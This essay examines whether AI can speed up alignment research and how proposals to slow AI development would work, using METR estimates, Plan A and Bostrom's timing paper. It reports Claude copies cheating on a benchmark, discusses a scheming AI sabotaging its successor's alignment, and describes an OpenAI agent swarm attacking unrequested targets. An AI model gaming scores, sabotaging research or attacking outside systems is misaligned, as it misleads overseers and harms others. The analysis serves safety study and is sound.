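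OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, when both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Ten months was too short to test whether AI systems can do safety research. The episode is better evidence that companies find it hard to keep promises of computing power when they could use the same computers to build something they can sell.

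OpenAI still wants an automated researcher. It reports strong progress toward one that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The target date is eight months after the old team's deadline, and the system is now meant to make AI more capable as well as safer.

### What AI researchers have done so far

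Carlsmith divides alignment research into empirical work, such as running experiments on models, and conceptual work, such as deciding what a safe goal would be. He expects AI to take over the empirical work first because experiments give clearer feedback, which makes the AI's work easier to check. He hopes that progress there will make the conceptual work easier to automate safely.

Two experiments at Anthropic suggest that the first part of this is realistic. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), researchers gave a model a hidden flaw and asked an AI agent to find it without telling the agent what the flaw was. A single investigation identified the underlying cause 13 percent of the time. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the rate rose to 42 percent. The agents were already useful for finding leads, but a company that relied on them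 alone would have missed the flaw more than half the time.

In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic returned to the problem of a weak model supervising a stronger one, but went further and had AI invent new methods. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days on the best existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could run experiments and share their findings, reached 0.97 after about 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

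The best of the new methods scored 0.94 on a different set of math problems but only 0.47 on coding. It made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models. Some copies also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer and ignore the supervisor.

The researchers had picked a problem where a single number measures success, which is the kind AI is best at. Much of alignment has no such number. The experiment shows that AI can greatly speed up some alignment research once people have turned it into a well-defined task. But the AI also cheated, so even then somebody has to check how it got its score.

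### The speedup at Anthropic

The best public evidence on how much AI speeds up research as a whole comes from Anthropic and concerns capabilities research. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining data on staffing, computing power and internal benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi quotes METR as saying it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

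The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyze the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. People still directed the work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw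 signs that it soon might.

Employees who used the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Even if they were right, progress would speed up by much less, because research also needs computing power, and faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. In July, METR guessed that research overall would go twice as fast once researchers worked about 3.5 times as fast. If the same relationship held at higher speeds, a twelvefold gain would make research almost four times as fast. METR's lower estimate of a twofold speedup suggests that employees overstated their gains, or that the newest model had not been in use long enough for its effects to appear.

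METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Forecasters had also expected less than METR found. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, which Zvi also quotes, has Claude leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, around the date that OpenAI's old team had set for solving alignment.

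Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including forecasts of future models' performance and the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could disclose only that it had relied on redacted evidence and, in general terms, what kind. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. If he is right about the roadmap, publishing the evidence would bring strong AI closer.

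### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can reach it in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic says is not close. The second is for capabilities to advance as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace. This second way counts only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

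On 10 November, in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold applies if the company observes or expects the doubling. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model.

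Counting expectations is sensible because a benchmark shows that progress has sped up only after researchers have done the work that produced the new model. Anthropic admits in its prospectus that it noticed a past acceleration only afterward. Its August risk report had put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

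The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot evaluate an expectation without seeing the forecasts behind it, and Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. Once it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to watch for suspicious behavior by people and AI systems. It also plans to test its models' alignment more systematically. These measures would make automated research easier to supervise, but they do not require Anthropic to slow down.

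### When both kinds of research speed up

METR's estimate covers only half of what matters for the schedule, and no outside group seems to have made a similar estimate for safety research. The two speedups could be very different. Suppose safety needs N more years of work at the pace people manage without AI. If AI makes safety work s times as fast and capability work c times as fast, then:

calendar time = N / s

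capability progress in that time = N × c / s

If N is four years, s is 2 and c is 5, the safety work takes two calendar years, during which capabilities advance as far as they would have in ten years without AI's help. Without that help, the safety work would take four years, but capabilities would advance by only four years' worth.

| Capability speedup | Safety speedup | Calendar years to finish safety | Years' worth of capability progress |
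|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4 | 4 |
| 2x | 2x | 2 | 4 |
| 5x | 2x | 2 | 10 |
| 5x | 5x | 0.8 | 4 |
| 2x | 5x | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Now suppose that strong AI is six years of ordinary capability progress away, and that the safety work would take four years without AI's help. If AI speeds up capability research fivefold and safety research twofold, strong AI arrives after 1.2 years, when only 60 percent of the safety work is done. The safety work would have been finished two years early without AI's help, but now it is late, even though it is moving twice as fast. To finish in time in this example, safety research needs a speedup at least two-thirds as large as that of capability research.

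This is the most serious objection to the proposal, because an AI that can do alignment research can usually do capability research too. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* responds by proposing that much more frontier AI labor go to safety than companies would assign by default. Because safety starts with a small share, redirecting labor can have a large effect. Suppose a company raises safety's share of its AI labor from 5 percent to 50 percent, and that quadrupling the labor on either kind of research doubles its speed. Safety research then goes about 3.2 times as fast, while capability research slows by only 27 percent. The speedup for safety rises from 2 to about 6.3, and the speedup for capabilities falls from 5 to about 3.6. The four years of safety work would take under eight months, during which capabilities would advance by the equivalent of 2.3 years.

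So the plan can work even if AI is naturally better at capability research, provided that companies use it in this way, but they have strong reasons not to. According to Zvi's reading of the company's prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic has made AI that improves AI the core of its business plan and claims it would lose to its rivals without it. A company that believes this will find it hard to give half its AI labor to safety. OpenAI's team had trouble getting even the 20 percent it was promised.

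In a 2026 essay on restraining AI development, Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, agrees that time still matters even if AI does most or all of the alignment work. He wants society to be able to slow AI down when safety requires it. The AI 2040 scenario imagines a decade of AI-run research under a slowdown. Carlsmith still opposes giving up on technical safety to work only on restraint, because a slowdown is more useful if someone knows how to make automated alignment researchers safe.

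### Results that people cannot check

Producing research faster helps only if the research is correct. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that people can ultimately judge capability research by objective measures such as revenue, but can evaluate alignment only with their own fallible judgment. People can also retry a failed capability project, while a failure to align a powerful enough system may be permanent. The commenter concludes that capability research may be easier to automate, no matter how much effort people make.

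*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) criticizes a plan that starts by building agents for empirical alignment work and confirming that they are not scheming. Passing that test does not establish that an agent's results are correct, because the agent can still game an individual task, as some copies of Claude did in Anthropic's experiment.

Even a low error rate could matter. Suppose AI researchers produce 100 results, ten of them wrong, and reviewers catch eight of the errors. About 2 percent of the results that pass review are then wrong. If the case for switching on the next system depends on 30 such results all being right, and their errors are independent, there is only a 52 percent chance that the case is sound. A case with backup arguments can hold despite some mistakes. But if reviewers must approve thousands of results a week, they will probably catch fewer than eight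 in ten errors.

AI can also speed up checking. A company could ask several AI systems to try to refute each result, repeat the important experiments, and insert known mistakes to measure how many the reviewers find. This works well for catching faulty experiments but less well for catching a bad assumption that all the reviewers share, which is likely if they are copies of one model or learned from the same data.

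Sabotage is harder to handle than error, because a scheming AI would put its mistakes where it expected nobody to look. It could do excellent work on everything people can check and slightly worse work on the method for aligning its successor, which might then inherit the scheming AI's goals. Carlsmith counts scheming among the main ways the plan could fail, along with poor evaluation and a lack of time or resources. He still thinks the plan has a real chance of success and that people should pursue it vigorously.

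His strategy of starting with empirical work helps against both dangers. If an AI proposes a way to detect hidden goals, people can plant such goals in other models and see whether the method finds them, without having to trust the AI that invented it. But they have to assume that goals which arise naturally in a more capable system will be similar enough to the planted ones, and that assumption gets weaker with each generation.

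### Work that speeds up less

AI will also speed up some safety work more than the rest, and the slower part will limit the overall speedup. Suppose the four years of safety work in the earlier example are half engineering and half conceptual. If AI speeds up the engineering tenfold and the conceptual work by only 11 percent, the total falls by only half, to two years. Making the engineering infinitely fast would save just another ten weeks, while a large speedup of the conceptual work would save far more.

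AI's recent proofs in mathematics show that it can do very difficult theoretical work, so conceptual research may not stay slow for long. But much of alignment still lacks the exact problem statements that made those proofs possible. People may also want to settle some questions themselves, such as how much risk is acceptable or whose values an AI should follow, and finishing the AI's part of the work sooner won't speed up those debates.

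Experiments impose a different limit, because AI researchers that think quickly still have to wait for training runs to finish. If waiting for experiments took up half of the 25-year longest chain in Soares's toy model, thinking five times as fast would shorten the chain to 15 years, not five. More computers would shorten some of the waiting, and researchers could run several possible next experiments at once. But a test of whether a model stays honest over six months of real use would still take six months.

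## The case for slowing AI development until the research is done

If some safety work takes the same number of months however many AI researchers help, the only way to finish it in time is to delay the dangerous systems. Carlsmith argues for delay because developers need enough time before each new generation of AI to make sure it won't destroy humanity, and running out of time even once is enough to lose everything.

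Carlsmith thinks opponents of restraint often avoid admitting that, if humanity can survive some realistic situations only by slowing down, rejecting a slowdown means planning to die in those situations. This argument supports developing the ability to slow down later, which he calls "building the brakes", more strongly than it supports slowing down today. He thinks the harder questions are whether real governments could use the brakes and how much damage they would do in trying.

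### Two weeks, ten years or several decades

Current proposals differ widely in how long they would slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would make companies wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) recommends a US-China deal, called Plan A, under which reaching superintelligence would take about a decade. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would stop work toward superintelligence for as long as safety requires, potentially decades.

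| | Amodei's waits | Plan A | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60 to 90 days at first, longer if an agency extends it | About ten years | Open-ended |
| What starts it | A company trains a much more capable model | A US-China deal, which the scenario places in 2029 | An international agreement that countries build up in stages |
| What ends it | The wait runs out | Very high confidence that superintelligence would be aligned | Safeguards good enough to develop superintelligence safely |
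| Enforcement | Regulators, outside tests and evaluators inside companies | Joint inspection of chips and data centers | Limits on training, chip tracking and bans on dangerous research |

The proposals also differ in what they delay. Plan A lets companies build strong AI in the 2030s and delays only superintelligence. MIRI's agreement would stop progress well before strong AI, though people could keep using today's systems. Amodei wants to slow the whole process without stopping any of it.

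### What a short wait can buy

Amodei did not sign the 2023 open letter that asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that he could not see what anyone would have done with the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or attack computer networks in any serious way. Researchers can learn far more from today's models. He now thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spend it on alignment. If he is right, a year of delay shortly before that point would help much more than a year of delay in 2023 would have.

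Two developments changed Amodei's mind in 2026. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. The attacks did little damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

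Dario Amodei's September essay proposed that evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek an understanding with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. OpenAI had paused training GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before giving a limited group of users access to it.

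The November essay turned this into an outline for legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days, a qualified agency could extend it, and companies could use the new model for safety work in the meantime. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said this wait could grow over time.

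Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait Anthropic has offered almost worthless. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Anthropic has offered to slow to 85 when it needs to stop. For the sake of argument, he assumes that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI starts to improve itself rapidly, so a 14-day wait for each would add up to 12 weeks.

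Even 12 weeks is too high an estimate, because a company waiting to use a new model can keep developing the next one with its old model. Suppose, for illustration, that the old model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new model makes it three times as fast. In a 60-day wait, the company does work that would take 120 days without AI. With the new model, that work would have taken 40 days, so the wait sets the company back only 20 days.

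| Wait for each generation | Delay over six generations if all work stops | Delay if the company keeps using the old model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 days | 12 months | 4 months |
| 90 days | 18 months | 6 months |

Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. In this example, even the 90-day wait adds only half a year. Any longer delay would have to come from another part of his outline, which would let regulators block the training or deployment of a model if its abilities passed some threshold without a matching improvement in safety. He prefers this to a cap on computing power. Depending on how strict the threshold is, it could delay a company for years or not at all, and Amodei would leave an expert agency to set it.

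How companies use a delay matters as much as how long it lasts. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists the four areas Amodei wants to work on: more careful operations, alignment, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and better tests. Anthropic has put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. It plans to move more than 100 others, including some who lead capabilities research. These measures are a real sacrifice for a company whose business plan depends on improving its models quickly, but Amodei describes them as experiments, and Anthropic can end them whenever it likes.

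He agrees that voluntary action is not enough, because one careless company could endanger everyone. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* supports most of Amodei's outline but doubts that risk reports and audits would constrain a company that wanted to get around them. Zvi also wants a clearer answer about a full pause. Amodei rejects one partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first, but that is a reason not to pause alone, and it leaves open whether he would welcome a pause that included China.

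### Where the law stands

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for government help before Amodei did, in an open letter published on 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Developing such tools is close to what Carlsmith means by building the brakes.

Congress has not yet passed a law to slow AI development. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. Even if it became law this month, those measures would not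 apply until mid-2028, after Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A permanent ban would avoid arguments about when the safety research is finished, but it would also rule out ever using the results to build superintelligence.

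### Whether rivals would slow down too

A company can slow down alone, either by using up its lead over competitors or by dropping out of the race. Carlsmith points out that the first option gains no more time than the length of the lead, and that the second leaves the other companies just as dangerous. National regulation can make all the companies in one country slow down together. He is more hopeful about that than about international agreements, though still fairly pessimistic overall. He thinks it reasonable to demand at least as detailed a case for safety from AI companies as from nuclear power stations, but nobody has the authority to demand this of countries.

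Carlsmith thinks a race between two countries to build superintelligence may be closer to a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the other one will. Many people assume it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of human extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly.

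To see when slowing down pays, count extinction as 0 and a world led by one's own country as 1, and let w be the value of a world led by the rival. Suppose that going slowly together leads to something halfway between the two. If the rival holds back, holding back as well is better when:

0.90 × (1 + w) / 2 > 0.50, or w > 0.11

So a country should hold back unless it thinks a world led by its rival would be less than about a ninth as good as one it led itself. But if the rival races, losing to it is worth at most 0.40 and winning is worth 0.50, so the country should race too. Both countries racing and both waiting are then stable outcomes, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

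The result also depends on leaders believing in the danger. Suppose a leader thinks racing carries a 5 percent risk of extinction and going slowly carries 1 percent. That leader should hold back only if w is above 0.92, which means being almost indifferent about who wins. Two governments with such low estimates would race even if each were sure the other was willing to wait. Carlsmith accepts that some leaders may think this way, in which case the situation is worse than either game.

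In September, the American and Chinese governments both reacted badly to Amodei's proposal. President Trump refused a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. That suspicion has some basis, since Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. The two governments have since made some progress on a smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

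### How Plan A would work

Plan A assumes that the US and China will go on distrusting each other. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it as a recommendation. They present it as a year-by-year story because they think most policy proposals prove unworkable once somebody tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. In the story, the US government makes only good decisions, and every other government acts in its own interest, including by cheating when it would benefit.

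In the scenario, the US and China make the deal in 2029. Without it, AI companies would have reached superintelligence in 2030. China agrees because it shares the US's fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. The authors chose these dates for the story and would like a deal much sooner. Kokotajlo's own median date for strong AI is November 2028, before the deal begins.

In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) proposes that the two countries first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. This is the easy part, since only a few companies and factories design and make the chips, and nearly all are within reach of one government or the other. Inspectors would then look for the chips that already exist. Most are in data centers that use as much power as a city, and inspectors should be able to trace many of the others through sales records. The AI Futures Project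 estimates that the search would find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

All of these chips would go into licensed data centers where each country can inspect what the other is doing. Monitoring equipment would show whether anyone was training a forbidden model. Engineers would need one to two years to prepare it, so work has to start well before a deal. The plan would also make AI research public, which would let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders and make it harder for any one company to seize power.

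From the early 2030s, companies resume training stronger models under a shared limit on capabilities. The US and China raise this limit together, and everyone in the world gets access to the results. In the mid-2030s, the two countries stop raising it at about the level of the best human experts. The plan relies on containing these systems until researchers can trust them.

The AI systems then spend several years on alignment research. Alexander expects them to do tens of billions of researcher-years of work, though as in any plan to automate this research, it is uncertain whether AI can do it well. Running more copies won't speed up the steps that have to happen in order, so the systems would also have to work faster than people. In the best case, they would replace today's AI with a more mathematical kind that people could prove things about. MIRI had been looking for something like that,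 but with a small team and no treaty.

In the scenario, governments give the AI systems the final say over a few critical matters, such as the use of nuclear weapons, around 2040 if everyone is very confident that the systems are aligned. This is meant to stop people from undoing the arrangement by attacking each other or staging a coup. Elected leaders and officials still run ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterward, but Alexander thinks it should be delayed until 2100 if the aligned systems need that long to be sure.

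In speculative forecasts of the slowdown, by the mid-2030s AI at the level of top experts is doing most office work, the economy is more than doubling every year, and every citizen gets a share of the income. These forecasts matter to the politics of the plan because countries that grow rich under a deal have a reason to keep it.

Semafor's *View* found the plan less hostile to AI than expected, but thought it read like a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. The authors would partly agree, since they don't predict that it will happen. Alexander argues in its defense that big political changes happen in a crisis, when people turn to whatever plan is ready.

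### How long a deal could hold

Plan A expects the deal to break down eventually, so it doesn't simply wait as long as possible. Arms control treaties give some idea of how long the deal might last. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, until Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

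Lifland puts the risk that an AI deal dissolves, or becomes far less effective, at roughly 35 to 40 percent within five years, and thinks the two failures are about equally likely. He stresses how uncertain this is. If the risk stayed constant at the middle of his range, the chance that a deal was still working after t years would be:

P(still working) = 0.625^(t/5)

| Years after the deal | Still working | Not dissolved, though perhaps impaired |
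|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 96% |
| 5 | 63% | 81% |
| 10 | 39% | 66% |
| 20 | 15% | 44% |
| 30 | 6% | 29% |

On these figures, Plan A's ten-year schedule is more likely than not to fail. An open-ended halt would have to be far more durable than the deal Lifland imagines, since a yearly risk of 9 percent adds up to near-certain failure over a few decades. But the risk could fall once inspections become routine, or rise as people forget why they agreed to them. A deal that lasted only three years would still give researchers that time, and Carlsmith thinks even temporary restraint could make a significant difference.

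The authors also worry about the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors don't find. They assume each country hides as many chips as it can and uses them to train the most dangerous AI it can. They calculate that a secret project like this would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster. That gives the other participants about a decade to finish the safety research.

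This estimate depends on how quickly training gets cheaper. Say that a dangerous project needs as much computing power as all the chips that existed when the deal began, which is about 67 times what the hidden 1.5 percent can supply. If better algorithms cut the requirement by a factor g each year, the hidden chips are enough after:

years = ln(67) / ln(g)

| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Years until the hidden chips are enough |
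|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.8 |
| 2-fold | 6.1 |
| 1.5-fold | 10.4 |

The example is crude because the true requirement could be much higher or lower, and a secret project would also have to find its own algorithms. But it shows why a small share of hidden chips can become dangerous even if nobody secretly makes more. To keep the project more than ten years away, the other participants must limit the yearly fall in the requirement to about 1.5-fold.

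If training becomes cheap enough for any university to own the necessary computers, inspections will stop working. Alexander thinks governments could slow the fall in the cost of training with few downsides, but that stopping it might require authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown. He also wants to finish within a few decades because superintelligence might help prevent dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

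### Research that chips don't control

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan focused too much on data centers. He pointed out that nearly every breakthrough behind today's models came from researchers who shared their results openly. As long as they could keep doing so, he expected someone to publish a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted governments to restrict who may learn about advanced AI methods, as the US has done with military radar since the Second World War.

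Another reader replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of computing power for experiments, so controlling chips also slows the search for better methods. The project answered that Plan A does include significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. Banning researchers from discussing certain ideas would also make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is and whether a company's safety claims are true. The project was open to stricter rules if there were enough political support and some way to limit the harm.

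Keeping a highly efficient method secret could also undermine the deal. If only American and Chinese officials knew about it, each government could run it without the other finding out. The deal would then survive only if both feared misaligned AI so much that they refused to use the method even while suspecting the other of using it. The reader accepted that this would be very bad news but still preferred it to publication, since any delay gives people more time to find a way out.

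MIRI's agreement comes closer to what he wanted, because it would also ban research that brings superintelligence nearer or makes the agreement harder to check. That ban is harder to enforce than counting chips, because inspectors can see data centers by satellite but can't easily detect two researchers discussing an algorithm. MIRI's team concedes that its agreement would give up some benefits of AI, might leak sensitive information through inspections and could help authoritarian governments, but they think racing is worse.

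One contributor to the scenario preferred a different compromise. Governments would restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve as fast as the remaining chips allowed, instead of building many more data centers and holding back algorithms. He thought restricting chips could by itself provide 15 to 30 more years in many possible futures.

### If the deal breaks

Slowing AI development can leave unused potential for further progress, which researchers call an overhang. Plan A deliberately creates a large one. Under the plan, the world has strong AI, huge numbers of chips and a rule against going further by the mid-2030s. If the deal collapses then, rivals could race from strong AI to superintelligence with far more computing power than they would have had in 2030, and the takeoff could be very fast.

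One proposed answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the other's data centers if the deal fails. A country that broke away would then risk losing the computers it needed to win. The threat deters only if both sides believe it, and acting on it could start a war. Spreading AI across many companies and countries would also keep any single participant from getting much of a head start.

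Lifland's other answer is that even a deal that collapsed after three years would have helped, because researchers would have used better AI systems to make progress on alignment, and governments might have used them to make better decisions. He suspects AI could help stabilize the deal, for instance by improving the technology for checking compliance, but he isn't confident because rapid progress could also be destabilizing.

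The ceiling is another weak point because each time the US and China consider raising it, someone has to judge whether the next level is safe while companies that want to sell better models push for approval. A treaty can define a chip, but nobody has written a rule that reliably separates a good safety case from a bad one. Critics think Plan A makes sense only with much better government than the world seems likely to have. Plan A expresses the hope that trustworthy AI forecasters will help voters and officials choose well. One critic replied that poor public reasoning has little to do with a lack of better AI, because people could already build better social media and mostly haven't.

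Lifland concedes part of this. He thinks a catastrophe caused by raising the ceiling too fast is more likely under Plan A than under a simple halt.

### What the time is for

The AI Futures Project describes a halt called Plan S. Supporters summarize it as training no new AI until there is a very strong consensus that doing so is a good idea. In the version the project's members like best, capabilities stand still for at least three to five years and then advance much more slowly than in Plan A. A simple rule is easier to negotiate and harder to get wrong, and humanity has followed a similar one before, on human cloning.

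Plan S needs the deal to last longer, however, because people would do most of the research themselves, with no AI stronger than what exists when the halt begins. In an invented example, the deal has to hold until the safety work is finished. That work goes at today's pace throughout under Plan S, but under Plan A it becomes ten times as fast after five years, once AI reaches the level of top experts. Plan A also carries some extra risk of catastrophe from raising the ceiling too far.

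| Work left at today's pace | Yearly risk to the deal | Plan S finishes | Plan A finishes, before its extra risk | Plan S is better if the extra risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9% | 39% | 60% | 34% |
| 30 years | 9% | 6% | 49% | 88% |
| 10 years | 2% | 82% | 89% | 9% |
| 30 years | 2% | 55% | 86% | 37% |

If the yearly risk of a deal failing is 9 percent, which is about Lifland's estimate, Plan A can be quite dangerous and still be better than Plan S. If deals are much more durable than he thinks and only ten years of work remain, an extra risk of 10 percent from Plan A is enough to make Plan S better. Lifland reasons similarly. He prefers Plan A because he expects deals to fail, and says the two plans would be close, with Plan S possibly better, if that risk were very low.

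This comparison depends mostly on the tenfold speedup. If AI at the level of top experts added nothing to the research that matters, Plan A would be more dangerous than Plan S and finish no sooner. Some critics expect roughly this, because they think current AI is good at tasks that were never holding alignment research back. They see no reason to approach dangerous levels of ability to get more of the same help. They also think "train nothing new" is a natural line for countries to agree on, and that an agreement allowing some new training would be harder to maintain.

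Plan S has its own problem with hidden chips. Under Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little, because everyone else would have far more chips and strong AI as well. The same project might give its owner a decisive advantage after a long halt under Plan S, especially if countries had dismantled the chip industry.

Supporters of a long halt would also use the time to make people smarter, through genetics or brain implants. Yudkowsky and Soares thought this should come before work on the technical problem. When a reader asked why Plan S left it out, Kokotajlo replied in the AI Futures Project's discussion that it was only one of several ways the world could become better prepared. Others included more reliable lie detectors, better public reasoning and a rule requiring developers to prove their systems safe before building them. He also worried that enhanced people might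 race to superintelligence even faster, or that early brain implants might damage their users' judgment.

The reader thought enhancement belonged in a different class from the other items on that list. If everyone's intelligence rose by three standard deviations, the average person would be about as intelligent as the top one in 740 people are today. Such people might solve problems that nobody can state now, or find ways to put off superintelligence for longer. The reader suspected that humanity could be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon, in which case a decade of research by anyone alive today would achieve little.

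Kokotajlo thought a change on that scale was almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60, because most people would have to accept the technology first. Enhancing a few future researchers could happen sooner, but a child born in 2030 would not turn 25 until 2055. At the failure rate Lifland expects, a deal made in 2030 would have about a 10 percent chance of still working then.

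## The case against waiting too long

Many of the people who agreed to a halt lasting until the 2050s would die before it ended. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, most of them from aging and disease. If superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, a long delay would lead to a great many avoidable deaths even if it went exactly as planned. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how much of this loss is worth accepting for a safer launch.

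The philosopher Nick Bostrom's earlier work did much to draw attention to the danger of human extinction from AI. In this paper he takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people alive now and not those of future generations. He also sets aside stranger questions, such as whether AI systems could have moral status. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will certainly die without it.

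### Now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. For simplicity, he treats the launch as a single event that either kills everyone immediately or succeeds. Let m0 be a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and m1 the yearly chance after a successful launch. If these chances stay constant, remaining life expectancy is 1/m0 without a launch and 1/m1 after a successful one. Let q0 and q1 be the quality of life before and after. Launching then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if the risk of catastrophe is below:

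1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone's annual chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If life gets longer but no better, building superintelligence would raise average life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

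This figure applies only if the alternative is never launching. Someone who could wait for a safer launch should often wait even when the risk is much lower. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said it would be highly misleading to call a 97 percent risk acceptable on this basis, because the calculation ignores many important factors.

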